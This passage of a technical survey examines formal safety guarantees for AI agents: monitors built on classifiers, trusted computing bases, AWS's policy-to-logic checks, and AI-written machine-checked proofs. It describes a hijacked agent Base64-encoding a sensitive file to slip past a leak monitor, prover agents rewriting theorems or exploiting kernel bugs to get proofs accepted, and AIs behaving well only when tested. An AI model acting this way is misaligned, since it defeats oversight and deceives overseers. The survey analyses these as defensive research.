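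The first is plausible for a classifier that reads a company's own payroll file, because outsiders didn't write it. The monitor also classifies the original and tracks its copies, so disguising a copy doesn't lower its label. The redaction tool is more vulnerable, because a hijacked agent chooses what to give it.

Suppose the agent first converts `a.txt` to Base64, which encodes the text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The monitor treats the encoded file as a copy and keeps its 0.9 probability. The agent then runs the redaction tool, which finds no names in the string and changes nothing. The monitor still uses a 10 percent failure rate for redaction, so it calculates a risk of at most 0.1. The real risk is 0.9, and the file goes out even under the strictest limit in the tests. A better rule could accept redaction only on readable originals, but someone would have to anticipate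 this problem when writing the rule.

The second justification holds only if the detector withstands everything an attacker might try. Robustness to particular small changes is not enough when the attacker can rewrite or translate the whole text.

Without the assumption, the monitor has to allow that any detector an attacker can reach might always fail. In the example with four commands, this raises the bound from 0.30 to 1. The theorem still holds, but the monitor treats every doubtful file as sensitive until someone trustworthy clears it. It can still use facts that need no detector, such as where a message is going or whether a file is new and empty.

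Half a year earlier, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a monitor is right 99 percent of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1 percent. They thought building provable defences on such a foundation was "perhaps impossible". Two of them, Mihai Christodorescu and Somesh Jha, also co-authored the new method. It does not really address the warning, because its proven bound covers errors that occur by chance and assumes that attackers can't cause more of them.

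### Whether models belong in the trusted computing base

Designers of agent systems disagree about whether a model can be part of the trusted computing base (TCB), and most leave models out. *Kairos* (2026) includes only the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer in its TCB. It guarantees that every effect passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside ever observes a refused effect. These guarantees hold however the monitor decides, so a classifier's mistake can't break them, but they don't ensure that the monitor decides well. *Kairos* also assumes that the model provider does not collude with the attacker.

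*PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's long-term memory, lists no model in its TCB either. Its single-user theorems hold even if either of the components that read content for the agent is adversarial. They rely on labels that the attacker can't control and on a channel that distinguishes what the user typed from what they pasted. *Agent libOS* (2026) leaves the model's output out of its TCB but includes the human operator whenever the system accepts that person's approval. Including the operator is sensible, since a tired operator can approve a leak. Bhattarai and Vu require even the component that assigns labels to work without a language model.

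Keeping models out of the TCB is harder when a rule depends on what the data means. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, place classifiers outside the TCB but acknowledge that some policy decisions may depend on them. They say that deterministic enforcement applies to the decision, not to the classifier. But under a rule such as "send no personal data", the system still sends any medical record that the classifier misses, so the classifier is part of the TCB even if the design places it outside.

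Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, apply the conditional guarantee to this case. They bound the chance of an unsafe action by the chance that the monitor's facts are wrong plus the chance that its rules fail when the facts are correct. Their proofs cover only the second part. In their evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8 percent of the events that violated a policy, and they use the same distinction to interpret the remaining failures.

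Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) are more candid about the classifiers in *AgentKernel*. One language model screens incoming text for hidden instructions, and another judges doubtful actions. They leave both models out of their formal list of trusted parts, but in discussing limitations they count both as part of the TCB, because the models affect what reaches the agent and what the agent may do. They also admit that they have not minimised the TCB.

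The two accounts are compatible if they concern different properties. AgentKernel gives each agent a signed set of permissions that no classifier can extend, so the classifiers are outside the TCB for the guarantee that the agent stays within those permissions. But any guarantee that hidden instructions won't reach the agent, or cause it to misuse its permissions, includes the classifiers in its TCB.

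Model weights belong in the TCB only if the safety guarantee depends on the model behaving well. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts "core model weights and system prompt" as part of the TCB, while also calling the language model an untrusted code generator. It defines the TCB to include any component whose compromise undermines security, and someone who alters the weights could certainly plant a backdoor. But a monitor like that of *Kairos* already assumes an adversarial agent, so a backdoor gives the model no new way past the monitor's checks.

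A classifier can also improve security without joining the TCB if it can only add refusals to those of an exact rule. If the classifier fails, the exact rule still applies. Similarly, a broken search for access rights in Lampson and colleagues' design could only cause a wrongful refusal. The monitor of Solko-Breslin and colleagues, however, can let a file out because of a low classifier score, so the classifier and the test data behind its error rate are both in the TCB.

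## Natural-language rules translated into logic by a language model

The classifiers in the previous section supply a monitor with facts. A language model can supply the rules, which appeals to companies whose policies are written only in handbooks. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered a service for this, Automated Reasoning checks, to all its customers since August 2025. A model translates a written policy into logic, and a solver then tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from it. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers obey a customer's rules. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the fullest test results.

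### From handbook to rules

The service splits the policy document into passages. For each passage, a language model picks out the statements that logic can express and writes variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. If a rule is malformed, the model sees the error and tries again. The service then combines the passages, merging variables that have similar meanings. A rule about parental leave might look like this, where `=>` means "if … then":

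```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

People can review the rules before anyone relies on them. An automatic check flags unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers who can't read SMT-LIB get an English version generated from fixed templates, so that no model can introduce new errors. The solver also generates scenarios that the rules allow, such as an eligible employee with three months' service, and the reviewer decides whether each should be possible.

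An and colleagues tried this on an airline's refund policy. The policy says that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, then later lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The model had turned both passages into rules without connecting them, so the rules contradicted each other for anyone denied boarding, and the service flagged the conflict. The policy also offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim, so a person needed to decide.

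The review took several person-hours. It raised the share of correct answers that the service approved from 25 to 45.5 percent and cut wrong approvals from two to none. But only 18 of the 62 test answers should have been rejected, and only about a third of the tests were new to the reviewers. Larger policies are harder to review. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. AWS advises customers in *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* to start with one section, because 10 well-tested rules are more useful than 100 untested ones.

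### From a chatbot's answer to a verdict

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. Three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P (full-time, 18 months) and a conclusion C (eligible). With M standing for the policy's rules, the possible verdicts are:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
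| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false |
| Satisfiable | M and P leave C open |
| Impossible | P contradicts M or itself |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the models agree |
| No translation | The policy has no variables for what the text says |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |

By default all three models must agree. The solver compares the meanings of their formulas, so differences in wording don't matter.

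A solver can find options that a language model overlooks. In an example from An and colleagues, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10 percent, for a total of $35.75. Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar and use them for up to half the fee, but using credits caps the discount at 25 percent. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that they don't have enough. Two Claude models agreed with the chatbot, but the solver found that $15 of credits, bought for $9, brings the total down to $35.34.

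The verdict was Satisfiable, because the rules don't determine whether the visitor buys credits. But someone who asks whether $35.40 is enough wants to know whether *some* way of paying works. One does, so the chatbot's answer is wrong. The service's logic can't express that question because it has no quantifiers, the symbols for "some" and "all". An and colleagues left quantifiers out because written policies rarely need complicated ones.

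### Twelve months or thirteen

AWS's documentation contains an example of a correct solver working from a wrong translation. The sample policy in *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* gives parental leave to full-time employees with "at least 12 months" of service. *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* repairs a policy whose source document requires "12+ months", but the repaired rule, printed above, requires *more* than 12. AWS also suggests a companion rule that denies leave to full-time employees with 12 months or less.

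Now a full-time employee with exactly 12 months' service asks about leave:

| Chatbot's answer | Under the handbook | Verdict with both rules | Verdict with the first rule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you are eligible" | Correct | Invalid | Satisfiable |
| "No, you are not eligible" | Wrong | Valid | Satisfiable |

The solver has made no mistake. The three models can translate the question perfectly and agree completely, so the service reports its highest confidence. The variable also counts only complete months, so it stays at 12 for a month after an employee's first anniversary, and during that month the service can prove the wrong answer.

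The models can also mistranslate the question. AWS warns that "2 years" may become `tenureMonths = 2` if the variable's description doesn't explain the conversion. The solver would then prove that an employee with two years' service must wait. In *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, AWS acknowledges that the translation "may contain errors" and that the solver's result is right if the translation is. The guarantee is again conditional, and now depends on both the rules and the translation of every question and answer being correct.

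A translation may also leave something out. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS gives the example of a student who says that a fake doctor's note allows late homework. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the service may still judge the claim Valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but it only reports findings, so the customer's software has to act on the warning.

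### How often the verdicts are right

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers to questions about 59 documents. Of these, 377 were correct. They made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition or reversing a claim. The models translated the documents into rules, and nobody reviewed them. The researchers ran each answer three times, for 1,689 verdicts, and compared the service with other methods, including a language model that judged the answers without any logic:

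| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, all three translations agree | 14.9% | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| AWS, two of three agree | 16.9% | 14 | 6.8% | 99.2% |
| AWS, one translation | 28.0% | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 55.0% | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |

"Soundness" here is 1 minus the share of all verdicts that were wrong approvals. This measure is generous because a service that never approved anything would score 100 percent, and one that approved everything would score 99 percent if the chatbot was right 99 percent of the time. An and colleagues chose it because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. But a user who sees "Valid" needs to know what share of approvals are wrong, which was 10 of 179.

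The service failed to approve a correct answer in 962 of 1,131 runs, or 85 percent. This count includes both correct answers it called Invalid and those it left undecided, because the published totals don't separate them. An and colleagues say a missing approval is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent.

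Each revision also gives a wrong answer another chance to be approved. In a separate test, the service checked answers to 14 questions that the documents didn't answer. After up to ten revisions, it had approved an answer to only one of them, while checkers based on language models alone had approved answers to between 9 and 14.

The main test provides less support for the promise of rigorous guarantees. The service's approvals were wrong 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 7.3 percent for Claude alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Claude also approved almost four times as many correct answers. The stronger argument for the service is that it shows its rules and translations, so a person who finds a wrong rule can correct it for every later question.

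### Three models, one mistake

Requiring the three models to agree removed fewer wrong approvals than it would have if their errors were independent. With one translation, the service wrongly approved 27 of the 558 runs on answers that deserved rejection, or 4.8 percent. Requiring agreement reduced that to 10. If each model erred independently at the 4.8 percent rate, all three would be wrong together about once in 9,000 runs, and we would expect about 0.06 wrong approvals in the test.

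This is partly because all three models use the same rules, so a wrong rule causes errors in all of them. They may also misread the same difficult sentences, since language models learn from much the same text. The published results don't show how much each cause contributed. Requiring agreement also removed almost half of the correct approvals, so the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8 to 5.6 percent.

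*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a tool AWS introduced in June 2026 that rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations less common. Clearer descriptions should help, but a description that is clear but wrong will also lead the models to produce the same translation.

### Well-formed translations with the wrong meaning

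*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found the same weakness in agents' plans and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. Models usually produce well-formed formulas, but on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of their translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Describing a whole planning problem is probably harder than translating a leave rule, so these rates may not apply to AWS's service. The review also gives seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

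The reference answers used to score these translations can also be wrong. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates English into temporal logic, the kind of logic CaMeLoT uses for its rules about plans. Its developers found so many ambiguities and inconsistencies in the standard benchmarks that they removed 48.43 percent of the data. On the two most strictly filtered sets, the system scored 96.4 and 100 percent. It did worse on driving laws, mainly because the vocabulary available for the formulas had gaps.

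In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that starts in a safe state always stays in one, but their first assumption is that its actions are translated faithfully into logic. The agent must describe each action in a fixed set of fields, which a dictionary converts into logic without using a model. The solver Z3 then checks the action against the current state and a set of safety axioms. A blocked action changes nothing. For a permitted action, the proof uses Assumption 1, "Structured Intent Fidelity", to conclude that the real action does what its formula describes and has no other effects. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translating open-ended language into logic is still a research problem, and they keep the list of actions short so that people can check every translation by hand.

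The translation must also be complete. Z3 permits an action if the action, the state and the axioms *can* all be true together. Suppose an axiom requires approval for transfers above $10,000, and nothing records whether anyone approved a transfer of $20,000. Z3 can then set the missing approval to true, and the transfer goes ahead. AWS's service would return Satisfiable, not Valid, for the claim that this transfer is allowed.

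### Catching the wrong boundary

Many automatic checks would miss the error in the leave rule. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts rules in the policy language Cedar and a deterministic program checks them for bad syntax, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A rule with "more than 12" in place of "at least 12" would pass these checks. A second language model checks the meaning of the rules, and it may or may not catch the error.

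Palumbo and colleagues also use a model, but give it only the formal rule and not the original text. The model describes the rule in English, and the system then compares this description with the policy. If the policy requires "at least 12 months" but the formal rule requires "more than 12 months", the policy's wording can't influence the description, so the difference is easier to spot.

Tests can catch the error if they include a case at 12 months, the only point where the two versions of the rule differ. Both give the same verdict at 3, 18 and 24 months. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites research on this problem, in which a wrong translation still produces the expected verdict. AWS recommends testing boundary conditions in *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*. AWS can also generate tests from the source document (*Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025),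 but if the generated test has the boundary wrong, the wrong rule will pass it.

A solver given two versions of the rule can itself find a case where they give different results. For "at least 12" and "more than 12", that case is 12, and anyone who knows the policy can say which result is right. AWS's service already does this when the models disagree about a chatbot's answer, and NeuroSTAR does something similar with competing formulas. AWS could apply the same method to the rules by having several models translate the handbook separately, but this would help only if at least one of them got the boundary right.

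The translated rules can also be compared with a property that people have written. In *ActGov*, a system for controlling agents' tool calls, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) have a model draft the policies. Z3 then searches for a situation in which the policies allow something that a safety property forbids. If it finds one, the policies go back for revision, and administrators confirm the final version. This works best when one short property covers many rules, such as a ban on sending data out because of untrusted instructions. For the leave policy, the property would be about as long as the rule, and its writer could make the same mistake about 12 months.

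ActGov's search can cover every case because its policies use a fixed vocabulary in which each term has only a few possible values. The small vocabulary also limits the mistakes the translator can make. But a language model fills in some of those values while the agent runs, such as whether a piece of data came from an untrusted source, so ActGov depends on the model's classifications as well as on its rules.

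## Proofs written by AI and checked by a small program

A small program called the proof kernel checks each proof that a language model writes and rejects the bad ones. A model that only writes proofs therefore can't do the damage of one that translates rules, which can spoil every decision that depends on those rules. Designers can leave the proof-writing model out of the trusted computing base (TCB). In October and November 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published proofs of this kind, millions of lines long, about software that people already use.

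### Proof-carrying code

George Necula described the arrangement in *Proof-Carrying Code* in 1997. An operating system would run a stranger's program inside its kernel, where one bad memory access can crash the machine, only if the program came with a proof that it was safe. An early test case was the packet filter, a small program that picks out network traffic of interest.

Suppose a filter reads byte 23 of every packet, and the operating system guarantees that packets are at least 64 bytes long. Filters may read only within the packet. A trusted program goes through the filter's machine code and works out what has to be true for the filter to obey this rule:

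len ≥ 64 ⇒ 0 ≤ 23 < len.

The stranger supplies a proof of this formula, and the system checks it once, before the filter first runs. The filter can then run at full speed because it needs no safety checks while running.

It doesn't matter who wrote the filter and the proof, or whether somebody tampered with them in transit. If an attacker changes the 23 to 230, the formula becomes false for short packets and has no proof. If the attacker changes it to 30, the formula is still true. The filter then reads the wrong byte and may pick the wrong packets, but it still can't read outside the packet, which is all the rule forbids.

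For a long time, the hard part was finding the proofs. Compilers could automatically produce proofs of simple properties such as memory safety, but proving deeper properties took experts years, as it did for seL4. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage of AI proof-writing, when Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert as its "project manager".

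The kernel still does a simple check. In the proof assistant Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is a term, a kind of expression. The kernel works out the term's type by fixed rules and accepts the proof if that type matches the theorem. The check is the same whether the term came from a mathematician, a search program or a language model, and earlier failed attempts don't affect it.

### Signal's compiled code

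The Signal protocol encrypts messages in the Signal app, Google Messages and WhatsApp. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of `libsignal`, the protocol's reference implementation. The proofs cover PQXDH, the handshake in which two phones first agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. There are four main properties:

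- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper can't learn the key from the handshake.
- Authentication: messages really come from the person they appear to come from.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the phones have exchanged fresh keys.

Somebody first had to turn these sentences into Lean, including definitions of what an attacker can do and what counts as a secret. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind's announcement that researchers drafted the specifications with the help of several models and that human experts reviewed every one. The models therefore helped write the specifications as well as the proofs. If the experts missed an error in a specification, the kernel would not catch it, because it only checks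 that the proof is valid for the specification it is given.

The specifications come in two styles. A symbolic proof assumes that encrypted messages can be read only with the right key, and covers every way an attacker could intercept, combine and resend messages. A computational proof allows the attacker to run any efficient algorithm and puts an upper limit on the chance of success, assuming that the underlying cryptographic functions are hard to break. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof covers handshake secrecy against an attacker who later gets a quantum computer.

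The next part is a formal model of AArch64, the instruction set of most phones. It defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory. For example, `ADD X0, X1, X2` sets register X0 to (X1 + X2) mod 2⁶⁴. With such a model, one can reason about the compiled program instruction by instruction in a proof, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Other projects start from the source code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) uses tools that translate cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI provers complete the proofs. Source code is easier to read, but the theorem is then about the translation, so a mistake in the translator or the compiler can leave the running program unprotected by the proof.

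In DeepMind's system, prover agents based on Gemini work on the theorems without human guidance. A gatekeeper accepts their work only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. Checking against that specification matters because an agent that can't prove a theorem may change the theorem instead. It could redefine "secret" so that everything qualifies, or add the desired conclusion as an axiom, and the kernel would accept the resulting proof.

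### Six and a half million lines on top of 26,000

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which nobody has to read because Lean's kernel checks them. By their own count, Chaudhuri and colleagues trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, as well as the kernel, and people do have to read those lines.

That is only 0.4 percent of the total, but it is about three times as long as seL4's C code and far longer than the 32-line car monitor that checks LiDAR certificates. Some of it should be easier to trust than its length suggests, because engineers can test a processor model against real processors and reuse it for other programs. The definition of an attacker has no such independent check, so it depends on careful readers.

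The agents also audited the finished work and flagged about one percent of the codebase for a human to recheck. If this means one percent of all the Lean code, the flagged code is about 65,000 lines long, which is longer than the trusted part.

DeepMind found no new flaws in the code it covered. To test the method, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into test programs, and the agents proved that each one violated a symbolic security theorem. This is a sensible test of the specification, because the broken programs would have satisfied theorems that were too weak. Proving a violation is also better evidence than failing to prove security, which might only mean that the agents gave up too early. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

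The agents verified only a small command-line program, linked with `libsignal`, that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the Android and iOS apps, side-channel attacks and key generation as outside the proofs. Because the proofs leave out key generation, they assume that the keys are unpredictable. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read the messages, and the theorems would still hold.

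### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied a much simpler property to many more programs, targeting 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and checks for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned such tests into proofs.

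The theorem has the same form for each of 239 test programs: for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could never cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs.

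| | Signal | 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Four security properties of a protocol | No crashes or memory errors |
| Lines of proof | About 6.5 million | About 180 million |
| Processor model | AArch64 | RISC-V |
| Proof assistant | Lean | Rocq |
| Source of the specification | Written for the project, with expert review | Existing fuzz tests |

The two projects needed roughly similar amounts of proof per machine instruction. Antipov's *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (2026) puts the Signal code at 560 kilobytes. At four bytes each, that is at most about 140,000 instructions, so the proof has at least 45 lines per instruction. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a library program with 18,000 instructions, or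 about 33 lines per instruction.

Basing the theorems on existing tests largely avoids the specification problem, because nobody has to define what a library should compute, but the resulting guarantee is weak. A decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, so it would satisfy the theorem unless the fuzz test also checked the output. Anthropic proved something stronger for one well-known component, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for the format.

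OpenNET reports that the attempts to prove these theorems also led Claude to find and fix hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. This is probably the most useful result for ordinary users so far. Where Claude changed the code, though, the theorem covers only the repaired version, and people with the old version installed still have the bug.

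The theorems also assume that each program is a single-threaded binary with a fixed amount of memory, running on RISC-V under a modelled version of Linux. Most computers that use these libraries have x86 or ARM processors, which run different machine code that the theorems don't cover. A library that never misuses memory on one processor usually won't on another, but that is an informal argument. Anthropic could not prove the property for some of the targets it tried, and it is publishing their specifications so that others can attempt the proofs.

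### A wrong rounding constant

Cryptographers had trouble with specifications before AI wrote any of these proofs. In February 2026, the company CE Labs wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of its cryptographic library libcrux. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* responded by reporting three errors in the library's specifications and proofs. The two companies were quarreling openly, but anyone can check the arithmetic in the response.

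The simplest error concerns ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. Part of the method expands a compressed number y of d bits by multiplying it by 3,329/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round a division by N, a program adds N/2 and then drops the remainder, so the correct formula is

⌊(3,329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Its author had apparently copied 1,664 from the reverse operation, where it is the right constant because that operation divides by 3,329.

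| d | y | Library's specification | ML-KEM standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Symbolic Software writes that the two formulas disagree on every input for the values of d in use. That is true for the smaller values, but at d = 11 they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs. Zero is one of the inputs where they agree, so a reviewer who tried it would have seen nothing wrong.

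The library's code used the correct constant, so no user was at risk from this error. A proof that the code matches the specification should therefore have failed, but the developers had told the proof tool to accept that step without checking it. The same setting hid a second error in the specification, a missing mathematical transform. In a third place, the tool accepted a plainly false lemma, that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit in one bit, because it skipped slow proofs by default. The project's documentation listed the module containing this lemma as fully verified.

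A complete check would have caught all three errors, which is a good argument for a strict checker. But if someone had written the code from the faulty specification, the code would have matched it, the proof would have passed, and the program would not have worked with other implementations.

The most serious flaws that Symbolic Software reported were in nearby unverified code. One was a 32-bit message counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the program reused numbers that must never repeat. An attacker could use the repeated numbers to read or forge messages.

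### When the kernel is wrong

Proof kernels are small, but they have had bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a postmortem on it in August 2026. A soundness bug lets someone prove a false statement, and from there any statement at all, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. They could, for example, prove that a program is secure even though it sends its keys to an attacker.

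Mathematicians rarely hit such bugs by accident. A prover agent is more likely to, since it may make millions of attempts and its training rewards any proof the kernel accepts, valid or not. Training can therefore lead the agent to exploit kernel bugs even if nobody intends it. The Reluplex project had a similar concern about rounding errors, but no program was being rewarded for finding them.

One remedy is to run each proof through a second kernel that other people wrote. If one kernel accepts a proof and the other rejects it, at least one of them has a bug. VeriPhy's separate checker for KeYmaera X proofs served the same purpose. The two kernels can still share a mistake in the logic they implement, but a proof that exploits an ordinary programming error in one will probably fail in the other.

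Xena also recommends testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet tested the code systematically in this way. The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the Lean statement, but a reader still has to check whether that statement matches the theorem in the paper.

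### What the processor model leaves out

A processor model defines the result of each instruction, but usually not how long the instruction takes or how much power it uses, and attackers can exploit both time and power. Suppose a program checks a 16-byte authentication tag by comparing it with the correct one, byte by byte, and stops at the first difference. The program is correct in the model, since it accepts a tag only if all 16 bytes match, but on a real processor it takes slightly longer when the first byte is right. An attacker who can measure that difference precisely can find the tag one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

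Good cryptographic libraries avoid such comparisons, but DeepMind's proofs would not reveal one, because they leave out side channels. seL4's proof that secrets do not leak also leaves out leaks through timing. Researchers could add time to the model, but manufacturers often don't publish exact timings, and these can depend on what other programs have left in the processor's caches.

Models may also leave out parallel programs. Anthropic's proofs assume a single thread, and Kraken, a Lean model of x64 processors described in slides from Lean (2026), is meant for sequential software that uses common registers and memory. If two threads write to the same memory at once, the outcome can depend on timing in a way these models can't represent.

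### Cheaper verified cores

DeepMind's project took four weeks and produced more than thirty times as many lines of proof as the seL4 project. Line counts favor AI, which may well write long-winded proofs, and the agents were proving different properties of a different kind of program. Still, work that once took a specialist team years now takes weeks. The change was also quick, since Lean's slides from June 2026 still listed one standard step, turning code and specifications into formulas to prove, as not having scaled in proof assistants.

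Writing the specification has not become easier to the same degree. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes proofs about a cryptographic protocol, where writing the trusted definitions was harder than writing the proofs. The checker rejected wrong proofs, but a person had to notice a wrong definition. The company made wrong definitions easier to notice by printing each English theorem beside its Lean version. The attempt also exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics, whose authors had claimed a slightly stronger form of privacy than they had achieved.

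If proofs were easier to produce, they could improve many of the cores that surround neural networks, such as Tether's system-call interpreter, which has not been proved correct. The LiDAR monitor's specification mistakenly allowed an empty certificate. A machine-checked proof of the whole argument, from the code to "no obstacle of this size is closer than the stopping distance", would have failed on that certificate and exposed the mistake. That final statement would also have been easier for people to review than the specification, because it is closer to what they want.

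### Why this does not work for perception

A network that recognises pedestrians can't be left out of the trusted computing base in this way. The lack of a specification hinders this approach just as it hinders direct verification, and better prover agents won't supply one.

A program that reads an XML file can have a complete specification because everything that matters is in the file. The correct label for a camera image, however, depends on what was in front of the camera. A life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a van could produce the same pixels as a real pedestrian. Those pixels would need the label "no pedestrian" in the first case and "pedestrian" in the second, so no formula about the pixels alone can define the right answer.

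Claude or Gemini could easily prove that a given network labels a given image "empty road". The kernel would check the proof, and the result would be true, but it would not show that the road is empty. The LiDAR certificate came closer to a useful proof because simple geometry links LiDAR readings to the road ahead. To prove something similar about a camera, somebody would have to describe how pedestrians, light, weather and lenses produce images, and then show that the description is true of real streets.

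## The proposal to guard powerful AI with a proof about the world

Some researchers want to write such a description anyway, and to extend it from streets to anything a powerful AI might affect. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call this approach "guaranteed safe AI" in their paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

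They argue that tests alone can't show that a powerful AI is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got past its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI might also recognise a test and behave well only during the test. Bridge building once had a similar problem. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

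### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The design has three parts. A world model formally describes how the environment responds to what the AI does. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier has to show that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

The braking car had small versions of all three: the equations of motion, the requirement d ≥ 0, and a theorem prover. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for far more. Their world model should cover "all potential future effects" that matter to the specification and, where it can't be exact, allow too many possibilities rather than too few. They still expect building such a model to be easier in some fields than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

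Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI schedules a country's power stations for an evening. Demand will be between 30 and 40 gigawatts (GW), and nobody can say how likely each value is. Two stations supply 5 GW each and have a 1 percent chance of breaking down. The specification allows at most a 0.1 percent chance of a blackout. Since demand has a range but no probabilities (this is called Knightian uncertainty), the verifier must check the whole range, and the worst case is 40 GW:

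| Capacity scheduled | Left if one station fails | Left if both fail | Chance of a blackout | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 GW | 37 GW | 32 GW | 1.99% | Reject |
| 46 GW | 41 GW | 36 GW | 0.01% | Accept |

These figures assume the breakdowns are independent. If one storm can knock out both stations, the second schedule's risk could be as high as 1 percent, ten times the limit. The proof would still be correct, because the world model assumed independence.

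### What the design has to trust

The AI that writes the schedule stays outside the trusted computing base (TCB). So does the program that searches for a proof, as with other machine-written proofs. But besides a proof checker of a few hundred lines, the TCB would contain:

- the world model, with all its assumptions about physics, people and chance;
- the safety specification;
- the measurements of the world's present state, which may come from a network and then need something like a perception contract;
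- the barrier that stops the AI from acting except through approved outputs;
- the hardware that carries out those outputs;
- the monitor that checks whether the world still matches the model, and the backup system that takes over if it doesn't.

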